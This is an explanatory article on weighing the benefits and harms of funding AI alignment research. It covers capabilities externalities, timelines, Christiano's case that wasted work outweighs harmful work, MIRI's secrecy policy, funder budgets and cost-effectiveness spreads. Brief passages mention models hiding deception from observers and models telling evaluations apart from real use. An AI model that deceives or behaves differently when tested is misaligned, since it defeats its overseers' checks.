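# Sign and magnitude in choosing which alignment research to support

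## What are the sign and the magnitude of a research project?

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend, without harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a press release about a public fund for such work, gives roughly this definition. Foundations, governments, individual donors and AI companies pay for alignment research, and they have to choose between projects whose effects may not be visible for years.

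The sign of a research project is whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). Its magnitude is how large that effect is, good or bad. A project that does more harm than good overall is net-negative. Safety research can be net-negative because knowledge about AI systems has more than one use. For example, a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of powerful systems that the researchers wanted more time to prepare for.

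Nobody knows a project's sign or magnitude in advance, so funders use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A project might have a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 5 units of harm, where a unit is whatever the funder cares about, such as a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4. A project certain to do 1 unit of good cannot do harm, but it has only a quarter of the expected value. The sign of the expected value also depends on the sizes of the outcomes. If the bad outcome were −20 instead of −5, the same probabilities would give 6 − 8 = −2.

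All of these figures should be counterfactual, meaning they should measure the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. If another team would have published the same result six months later, the project's contribution, whether good or harmful, is only the effect of having the result six months earlier.

### Three meanings of "harmful"

People who object to a project as harmful may mean that it could do harm, that it does harm on average, or that it is worth less than the best alternative use of the money. In the example, if *p* is the chance that the risky project goes badly, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 10 − 15*p*. The project could do harm whenever *p* is above zero, which is true of nearly any research worth doing. It does harm on average only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. If the alternative is the safe project worth +1, the safe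 project is the better use of the money once *p* exceeds 60%. At 63%, a funder should turn the risky project down even though it does some good on average, about +0.55.

Rejections of this last kind are routine. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to leave room for its most important bets (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). As a funder's budget grows, its best unfunded alternative gets weaker and the bar for funding falls towards zero. At zero, a project is worth less than the alternative only if it is harmful on average. But a shortage of staff time can keep the bar higher, and Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work.

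### The kinds of research in dispute

Arguments about sign often concern the same few lines of work. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. RLHF is part of "post-training", the stage after a model's initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a growing source of improvements in capability.

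Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A network is a vast set of numbers that training has adjusted, so its developers cannot directly see why it gave a particular answer. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning, partly hoping to catch deception that does not show in a model's behaviour.

Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also report that this testing has become less reliable because models more often tell tests apart from real use.

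### Capabilities externalities

The term "capabilities externality", for the side effect by which safety work makes AI systems more capable, comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022). If a researcher builds a model that scores better than an existing one on both safety and ordinary tasks, the gain in general ability is the externality. One of their examples is training on human preferences, which tends to produce smarter models because users prefer them. Another is work on truthfulness, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate across the board. They advise working on honesty and calibration (confidence that matches actual accuracy) instead.

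Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capabilities. A paper on detecting unusual inputs, for instance, would report the gain in detection alongside any change in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. This captures a method's direct effect on a model but misses a slower, indirect effect, in which a safety technique makes AI products attractive enough to draw in investment that speeds up the whole field. People now call this indirect effect a "capabilities externality" too, but it is much harder to measure.

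The corresponding aim is differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, sets a more demanding aim in *Safety and General Capabilities*, which also includes slowing down dangerous developments. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes capabilities that pose major risks, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world, from capabilities that would help people manage those risks. Forethought wants an international AI project to speed up the helpful ones. If this distinction is right, knowing that a project makes AI more capable as a side effect is not enough to judge whether that side effect is bad.

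### Whether faster progress is bad

Much of the worry about externalities depends on a view about timelines, meaning how long it will be until very powerful AI exists. Many people in the field want longer timelines because alignment is unsolved and each extra year gives researchers and governments a chance to prepare. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, expecting superintelligence to kill everyone and calling for a global ban on advanced AI. Anyone near their position would think a safety project that shortens timelines by a month does serious damage.

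Some people share the concern about safety but dispute that delay would help, because it could create an overhang. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later permit a sudden jump in capability. If algorithms stand still while chips pile up, the next algorithmic advance will run on far more hardware, and society will get less warning. Steady progress now would use up the overhang gradually. This argument assumes that hardware would keep accumulating during the slowdown, which might not happen if AI investment slumped.

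A different reply is that delay causes deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have on average 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a well-behaved superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching at once gives more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

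The choice between launching sooner and later is much closer than the lopsided choice between launching now and never. Someone with forty years left to live faces a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%, if that risk is constant. On those figures, waiting a year is justified if it raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to at least about 82%. Alignment research that makes faster progress than this would justify waiting even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom finds that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, and he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

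*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) likewise bases its case for acceleration on benefits to the billions of people now alive, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose *Full speed ahead* is a direct reply to Bostrom's paper, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and criticises the paper on that ground. Whether acceleration is good depends largely on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and he notes that his own 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who includes them. Two funders can therefore agree on every fact about a project, including that it will bring powerful AI a month closer, and still disagree about its sign.

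### Telling alignment research from capabilities research

Measuring a project's externality requires knowing which part of the project is safety work. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful terms for describing AI systems but not for sorting research. Discoveries often apply beyond the subject being studied. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life, and a real advance in understanding neural networks would also have many uses. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky considers most existing work useless or worse, while Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, has defended RLHF research. Most machine-learning research fits neither label, since it improves performance on a narrow task and generalises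 little.

Ngo therefore sorts research by features that are visible beforehand. One axis runs from average-case work, which raises typical performance, to worst-case work, which addresses rare and serious misbehaviour, especially the kind that a model might show only when it expects to escape detection. The other axis runs from engineering to science. By science he chiefly means studying a model's internal cognition rather than its outward behaviour. He classes work that is both worst-case and scientific as alignment research and average-case engineering as capabilities research, with a spectrum between them.

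A simpler proposal is to define alignment research by its purpose, as any work done mainly to make AI aligned. Researchers usually know their own goals better than anyone knows the long-run effects of their work. Ngo objects that some of the best interpretability work may come largely from curiosity, and that grants would go to applicants who profess the right motives. The definition could also include the work of a team that trains a frontier model and sincerely believes this helps safety. These are good objections to judging grant proposals by motive, but Ngo's axes are also proxies. A worst-case, scientific project can still speed up AI, and we can't tell how much from its position on the chart.

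*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, considers the effects of research and argues that the words "capabilities" and "alignment" both cover too much. It separates improvements within a paradigm, such as better settings for an existing model design, from the discovery of a new paradigm, such as a new design or a general law of how performance grows with scale. The author, who disclaims expertise, doubts that most interpretability research helps much with improvements within a paradigm, because ordinary capabilities research already goes through trial and error too quickly for the tools to add anything. The author is less confident about new paradigms.

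Even an apparently simple case is hard to score. Suppose an interpretability team publishes a result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field drops its usual methods to exploit it. The capabilities effect is the progress that follows minus the progress the same people would have made by their old methods. Nobody observes the progress they would have made, and as *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* points out, it could be the larger amount. The prospect of handing safety research over to AI systems has made it even harder to separate safety work from capabilities work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* is a debate about deliberately speeding up the abilities such systems would need.

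### Who pays

The best overview of the money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures for 2026 are estimates or stated plans. The largest are these:

| Funder | What it is | Expected giving to AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | over $1 billion |
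| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | up to $100 million, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $64 million |
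| Lightcone Commons | New grant process with several funders | $45 million |

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its expected total for 2026 exceeds the combined figure for the other twelve funders in Manifund's main table, so its view of which projects are harmful, or merely not good enough, is unusually influential. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less certain. By November, the foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June under "AI resilience", a heading that also covers biological security and AI's effects on young people.

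Some funds let other people choose which projects to support, which is known as regranting. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors" who decide independently, and it moved about $7 million between January and November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside evaluators, twelve of whom took part in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. It also has around 40 "speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which appears often in older discussions, closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

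Public money is smaller and often mixed with private money. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and the UK government lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. AI companies also give separately. NVIDIA has promised computing power, which it values at $250 million over five years, to safety and security research in Britain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 projects from an industry-backed fund that now appears to be winding down.

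Individual donors could soon outweigh all of these. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan (2026) says in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Neither sum is earmarked for AI safety, and global health and animal charities are hoping for a share. There are also few people to vet the grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

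## Why do some people say that the fear of doing harm gets too much weight?

People who make this complaint usually believe that a carefully chosen research project is much more likely to achieve nothing than to do serious harm. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2021 question-and-answer session on LessWrong. A reader asked him to imagine that, a hundred years from now, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. Christiano offered several explanations, but added that the possibility that "work doesn't matter" is typically far more important than the possibility that "work was net bad", at least for someone making a serious effort to do good.

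Christiano listed his explanations in roughly descending order of plausibility. The most plausible was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. The second was that he might persuade people of things that are false. If he is 80% confident of a conclusion and convinces everyone, there is a 20% chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction. He listed last the worry that alignment techniques bring dangerous AI sooner, which is behind most discussion of capabilities externalities.

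Christiano guesses that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, because small actions have unpredictable knock-on effects. But effects that nobody can foresee are no reason to prefer one project to another. Predictable harms could be a reason, but he thinks people greatly overestimate them, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. A safety researcher puts that effort into safety and is unlikely to transform something else by accident.

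### Shares of alignment and capabilities progress

Christiano applied this to the speed of AI development. Even if he worked full-time on making AI more capable, he would be a small part of a very large effort. He is a much larger part of the work that people would miss if faster progress left less time for it.

His argument amounts to an inequality. Suppose a project supplies a share *a* of all the alignment progress in some period and a share *c* of all the capabilities progress. Let *V* be the value of all that alignment progress, and *D* the damage that all the capabilities progress does by bringing powerful AI sooner. The project is net-negative only if

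*c* × *D* > *a* × *V*.

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that the world has 500 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers. A team of ten average alignment researchers supplies 2% of alignment progress, and its side effects speed up capabilities as much as five average capabilities researchers would, which is 0.01% of capabilities progress. If *V* is 100 units and *D* is 300, the team does 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of good and 0.0001 × 300 = 0.03 units of harm. Its side effects would have to be about 67 times larger before it did more harm than good.

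The result depends on alignment work being valuable enough. If *V* is only 1, the team does 0.02 units of good and 0.03 of harm, so it is net-negative. But its benefit is then 99% smaller, which already gives the team a good reason to do something else. Christiano similarly argues that if alignment work isn't helping much, he has more important reasons not to work on it than the risk of speeding up AI.

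This reply fails for someone who thinks that alignment research barely helps but that delay is still extremely valuable, perhaps because it gives governments time to agree on a ban. If *V* is 1 and *D* is 30,000, the team does 3 units of harm and almost no good. Yudkowsky holds a similar view. Christiano said he would feel differently if he found such a view convincing, but he had engaged with views like it and mostly rejected them.

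Another reader suggested that *c* might be much larger. If people who worry about AI safety are broadly right, they understand important things about the future of AI that most machine-learning researchers have got wrong, so they might contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group of ordinary researchers. In the example, if the team's side effects were worth a hundred times more than assumed, *c* would be 1% and the harm would be 3 units, which outweighs the 2 units of good. The team's share of alignment progress would not rise to match, because other alignment researchers have the same insight. The reader still agreed with Christiano's overall point. The main evidence on whether *c* was ever this large is the history of RLHF.

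One person also replied that projects in this area deserve more suspicion than most, because AI itself was started by people who wanted to do something useful for the world, and it may turn out very badly. This person agreed that wasted work is the bigger problem for thoughtful people, but thought an occasional nudge to think about harm was still worthwhile, because such people already spend far more effort on avoiding wasted work than on avoiding harm. This is compatible with nearly everything Christiano said, since a small risk can deserve more attention if it currently gets almost none.

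Christiano also made exceptions. He thinks the balance of benefit and harm is often different for people who are trying to gain political power or influence, or whose plans undermine somebody else's. In biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks, he is sympathetic to extreme caution because it seems easier to make things worse than better. He recommends that people sometimes ask themselves, and others, whether they are making the world worse, but he objects when tentative arguments about possible harm paralyse people.

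### The case against withdrawing

By 2023, some people thought this paralysis was already happening. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay posted on LessWrong that October, accuses the alignment community of caring more about slowing AI down than about making it go well.

The essay distinguishes three ways of slowing AI by whom they affect. Governments can impose rules or bans on everyone, including companies that don't care about the risk. Leading companies can agree to pause, which binds only those worried enough to join. Individuals can withdraw by refusing jobs in AI or keeping their alignment research private. The author has no general objection to slowing AI but thinks nearly all individual withdrawal is counterproductive.

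The essay quotes several people who recommended some form of withdrawal. Soares asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities and encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned that people who join the AI industry to help usually end up working on capabilities. Two researchers at Convergence Analysis suggested that interpretability researchers consider safer topics.

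According to the author, withdrawal of this kind has several costs:

- If worried people leave AI companies, less cautious people will build the most powerful systems.
- The companies will employ fewer alignment researchers, and those working elsewhere will have less computing power and no access to the newest models.
- Alignment researchers who keep their results from AI developers, or from each other, will make slower progress, and the developers won't use what they find.
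- Governments listen to prominent AI researchers. If everyone worried about the risk avoids the field, the expert consensus will be that no pause is necessary.
- Start-ups, investors and online communities interested in AI will contain fewer people willing to take the risk seriously.

The author adds that promising alignment research will nearly always have implications for capabilities, because a method for building a safe general intelligence must include some knowledge of how to build one at all. Researchers who avoid every topic that might speed up AI would therefore avoid the topics most likely to succeed.

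These drawbacks are real, but some are smaller now. In 2023 there were more qualified people than jobs in alignment research, so losing the jobs at the companies would have hurt. Philanthropic funding has since grown severalfold, although access to the companies' best models is still hard to replace.

A bigger gap, on the other side of the calculation, is that the author never estimates how much withdrawal slows AI and leaves readers to decide for themselves. The essay describes the loss of alignment progress at length but gives no figure for *c* in the inequality. The author still claims that the trade is bad on almost any view of how valuable a slowdown is. This is hard to accept because the author also expects alignment to be fairly easy and regards capabilities work at the main AI companies as clearly beneficial. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard would consider lost time much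 more harmful.

Commenters also disputed the argument about credibility. One pointed out that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned about the risk, are trusted partly because they don't work for a leading AI company. A field whose members were all paid by such companies would look less trustworthy. The author replied that Russell and Bengio became famous by publishing AI research, which young researchers worried about safety now avoid. The commenter accepted that this could matter in principle but thought the effect would take decades and that very powerful AI would probably arrive sooner.

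Another commenter thought the risks favoured caution. On this view, the best alignment research is theoretical and needs no large models. If the theorists are wrong and people heed their warnings, practical alignment work slows, but capabilities research slows even more. If the theorists are right and people ignore them, the field speeds up AI in exchange for less useful alignment work. The argument assumes that withdrawal slows capabilities research more than alignment research. Christiano's comparison suggests the opposite, since the people who withdraw are a large part of the alignment field and a tiny part of the AI industry.

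### Why people might overweight harm

Under *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, the author also gave three psychological explanations for the caution. People may be loss averse, so that their fear of making AI risk worse is stronger than their joy at reducing it. They may have a status quo bias, which leads them to see someone who works on AI as responsible for the problem, but not someone who stays out. And fear may distort their estimates of probability.

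The point about probability is the most useful because people can check it in their own reasoning. Any action's effects on AI risk, good or bad, are indirect and uncertain. The author thinks frightened people believe the indirect harms but doubt the indirect benefits. They find it plausible that publishing a capabilities paper will shorten timelines and so make a catastrophe more likely, but they are sceptical that a worried AI researcher lends credibility to the problem and so makes a catastrophe less likely. Both stories depend on several uncertain steps, so a fair estimate would discount both.

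The author offers this explanation from experience and gives no evidence for it. Surveys and grant records could show whether funders and researchers give harm too much weight.

### Judging case by case

The longest reply came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher. He disliked the essay's mocking tone and its treatment of the alignment community as a single body, but he agreed that most of the downsides were real. He thought people should weigh them case by case. For example, someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they are actually arguing for safety, and whether the job is changing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse.

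The author responded that most people would have far more impact if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce AI risk. Byrnes found this confused. He cares about timelines because he thinks more time makes a good outcome more likely, so they are already part of the question of how to reduce risk. Some actions shorten timelines by a trivial amount and bring large safety benefits, while others do the reverse, and someone who ignores timelines can't tell them apart.

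Byrnes also gave a reason, which the essay doesn't consider, to hold back some research. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, anyone building human-level AI will eventually have to discover. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately until somebody else publishes it, and then freely discuss any safety work that depends on it. Publishing early would have helped AI developers, and Byrnes considers waiting a clear win in such cases.

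This argument works best when nobody else needs the idea for safety research in the meantime. If ten other alignment researchers could have built on it, a three-year delay sets each of them back three years. Byrnes accepts that alignment researchers make better and faster progress when they share information. He publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds the decisions stressful, and says he will never know whether they were right. He still prefers deciding case by case to always publishing or always withholding.

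### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, adopted something close to a blanket policy against publishing. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers routinely post their papers online, and Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), described the policy as the most extreme reaction it had seen to the possible misuse of AI.

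MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than systems trained by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a network's numbers. Soares could not tell in advance whether success would also help people build more powerful systems. He compared discoveries like interval arithmetic with discoveries like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound on an answer instead of a single number. This gives a guarantee about errors but doesn't make computers faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like it. Probability theory can't sort photographs by itself, but modern machine learning grew out of it. The dangerous uses of such a discovery might not appear for years, so Soares wanted the option to delay publication for a very long time.

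Soares thought the danger would be smaller if timelines were short. If existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's theories would arrive too late to influence capabilities research, and their main effect would be to make those systems safer. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

Soares also expected the policy to make research faster. Staff had noticed that they shied away from new ideas when they didn't yet know whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Secrecy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it. He also thought MIRI's ideas were too unfinished to be much use to outsiders, so explaining them would take time and achieve little.

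However, Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, help researchers elsewhere, get scientific feedback, and raise money. MIRI would also bear the social and practical burden of keeping secrets. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would still speed up MIRI's research overall.

The problem for donors appeared within weeks. In December 2018 an independent reviewer of AI safety charities, who had given to MIRI for many years, decided not to donate, mainly because there was too little published work to judge. The reviewer saw a dilemma, because donors who fund secret research on trust may be supporting people who are achieving nothing, but refusing to fund it puts pressure on researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. One way out is for a major donor to read the secret work and vouch for it.

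MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), continued its support. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists $4.38 million from it that year, more than two-thirds of the support MIRI reported. But the same update announced that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a cause.

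*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written conversation on LessWrong, gives the clearest account of how secrecy affected day-to-day research. Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to insights about capabilities. The team could not share what he did tell them outside the group unless he approved.

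This was difficult to follow in practice, because the project's whole purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before team members could share an idea of their own, they had to work out how much of it came from him. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

Kwa now thinks the team was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The team feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up capabilities work there. Kwa thinks the team had too little evidence for this. This is a good example of people acting on a long, uncertain story about harm as though it were likely. The caution also had a more concrete downside. When the team finally discussed its work with an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

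Kwa suggests that a project like this one reverse MIRI's policy by working in public until it starts to get impressive results, then going private. A team is unlikely to produce a breakthrough all at once, and early secrecy protects ideas that will probably lead nowhere while limiting criticism when it would help most. This wouldn't work in a field where a single early idea could do great harm, but Kwa's team never came close to such an idea. After a year without impressive results, he was less worried about sharing most of what he had learned.

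Jeremy Gillen, who was also on the team, disagreed. He found the security rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months there than at any other time in his life, although he also considered the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Kwa blames inexperience and poor communication with Soares as well as secrecy, and he isn't sure that full access to Soares's ideas would have saved the project. Soares later added that he had been reluctant to spend much time on mentoring and had agreed to the arrangement without enthusiasm. These accounts make it hard to say how much harm the caution did. But MIRI's experience fits Christiano's view, because the organisation took great care to avoid harmful research and its main problem was research that didn't work.

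A defender of MIRI could answer that secrecy has to be judged by the chances at the time. MIRI believed that alignment was extremely hard, and Kwa illustrates why this matters with a graph that has AI capabilities on the horizontal axis and alignment progress on the vertical axis. A research agenda with large externalities is a long arrow pointing up and far to the right, while a more careful agenda is a short, steeper arrow.

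Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is 40 points away on the horizontal axis and that the less careful agenda gains one point of alignment for every point of capability. If solving alignment takes 30 points, this agenda gets there in time. If it takes 60, the world reaches human-level AI with only 40 points of alignment, and the agenda is net-negative in Kwa's terms because it has used up time that a more careful one could have turned into more alignment progress. So whether the agenda is good or bad depends on how hard alignment is. But the careful agenda must also make enough progress before other people's work brings human-level AI, and MIRI's agenda did not make enough.

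According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI has since made public communication and policy its top priority, because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for more detail about past projects, including at least the hours spent on any that were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was the reason for the policy on research, but was not why MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its outputs and budget.

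### Is the downside usually small?

The grantmaker Caleb Parikh made a broader claim on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. He wrote that almost all effective-altruist projects "have low downside risk in absolute terms", though he mainly had in mind projects with fewer than ten full-time staff. He was arguing that people on the forum were too fond of public criticism. He thought criticism discourages people from starting projects, and if few projects can do much harm, discouraging them has little benefit.

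One critic replied that this might be true only in an uninteresting sense, since most speculative projects have almost no effect, good or bad. A project that could do one unit of good or one unit of harm has a low downside in absolute terms, but the sign of its effect is still uncertain. Parikh's argument works only if the plausible good outcomes are much larger than the plausible bad ones, and the critic thought this was false.

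The critic's examples included FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder became a major donor to effective-altruist causes. Political work can backfire when another party takes power. Efforts to build a movement can weaken it or create opponents. AI companies can use safety research to look more responsible than they are, and evaluations might mainly speed up AI development.

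Parikh agreed with some of these points but thought that only FTX had a very large downside. He withdrew the words "almost all" and "in absolute terms", and said instead that the downside of most effective-altruist projects seems low, with exceptions. This slightly weaker claim may well be true, but it supports less caution about harm only if people can recognise the exceptions beforehand, or if the exceptions are too small to outweigh everything else. FTX was a large exception, and most of the people who took its money did not recognise it beforehand.

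Another forum user suggested that the prospect of harsh criticism would mostly deter projects that deserved to be criticized. Parikh agreed that this was a crux. He thought most of the projects people were considering were good, so criticism would have to single out the bad ones very accurately to be worth the harm to the rest.

The critic still thought it plausible that a lot of political action and movement building had done serious damage, and so was unsure whether to shut all of it down if that were possible. The critic had the same doubt about particular pieces of AI safety research, but definitely not about the field as a whole.

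## How unequal are the effects of projects, for good and for harm?

Parikh and his critic disagreed about whether a project's plausible good outcomes are much larger than its plausible bad ones. Nobody has good data on this for alignment research, but other fields do, and the best comes from global health. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which add together years lost to early death and years lived in poor health. If a year of deafness counts as a third of a lost year, a condition that leaves someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early causes 5 + 10 × ⅓, or about 8.3 DALYs. Economists divide the DALYs a programme prevents by its cost, which lets them compare programmes as different as surgery and handing out condoms.

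In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Toby Ord (2013) examined 108 such estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2). They ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best programme was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, which was surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS. Even among programmes against HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups such as sex workers was 1,400 times as cost-effective as that surgery. If every programme received the same amount of money, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit.

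A spread like this has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. A rough measure is also enough to compare programmes that differ this much. Economists disagree about how to weight disabilities and future years, and their choices can change a DALY figure by as much as a factor of two, but that hardly matters when programmes differ by a factor of a hundred. Ord accepted that the real differences might be smaller than the estimates, but if the best programme were a tenth as good as estimated and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

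### Other fields

Benjamin Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reviews all the comparisons he could find to check whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Because the single best estimate in a collection may be a fluke, he mostly compared the average of the top 2.5% with the median and the mean. The last column of the table gives the share of all benefits that the top 2.5% would produce if every programme received equal funding. For DCP2, this is 2.5% × 250 ÷ 23, or 27%.

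| Collection | Number of programmes | Top 2.5% compared with median | Top 2.5% compared with mean | Share of total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (DCP2) | 107 | 52 times | 11 times | 27% |
| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 times | 15 times | 38% |
| US social policy, beneficial programmes only | about 300 | 68 times | 16 times | 41% |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 41 | 220 times | 20 times | 48% (one programme) |
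| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | about 20 | 18 times | 8 times | 39% (one policy) |

The figures for the top 2.5% are noisy, since even in DCP2 they are based on only about three programmes. But the third edition of the same reference work and two collections from the World Health Organization gave similar ratios. In the third edition, the top 2.5% were at 38 times the median and 10 times the mean.

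Effects vary less within narrower collections. Among 19 ways of getting Americans to vote, the best was only 3.2 times as cost-effective as the median, and four had no measurable effect. In a British collection of teaching methods, the top 2.5% were 2.3 times as good as the median. Todd suggests that the teaching methods may look more equal partly because most of their figures combine the results of many studies, which removes some of the random error. If so, random error is also inflating the differences in the other collections.

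One apparent counterexample comes from AidGrade, an organisation that collects studies of aid programmes. The effects in its data nearly followed a bell curve, with only a slightly heavy tail. But its figures leave out what the programmes cost, and they count curing a fifth of patients of the common cold as equal to curing a fifth of patients of cancer. Todd expects correcting for both would produce a much wider spread.

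These ratios also depend on what the best programmes are compared with. Someone who picks a programme at random can expect the mean, because there is some chance of picking one of the best. In DCP2 the mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000, so the best programme is about 13 times as good as a random choice, but 60 times as good as the median. The gap may be narrower still for people who use common sense to choose. If they can rule out the worse half of the programmes, a random choice from the rest is worth nearly twice the mean.

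### Why the true differences are smaller

All of these figures are estimates, and the highest estimates are usually the ones most inflated by error. Suppose that 100 projects are all worth exactly 10 units, and that a funder's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 22. The funder chooses that project, expects 22 units and gets 10. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause the disappointment, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. The effect gets worse as the number of options grows and as the estimates become less reliable.

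Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. If someone measures the apparent winner again, the second result will usually be less impressive. The errors in this kind of research are large. Todd quotes the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that the result of a new development study typically differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. A programme that seems to raise test scores by half a standard deviation could easily turn out to have no effect, or twice the effect. In some fields, perhaps 20% to 50% of published findings fail to replicate.

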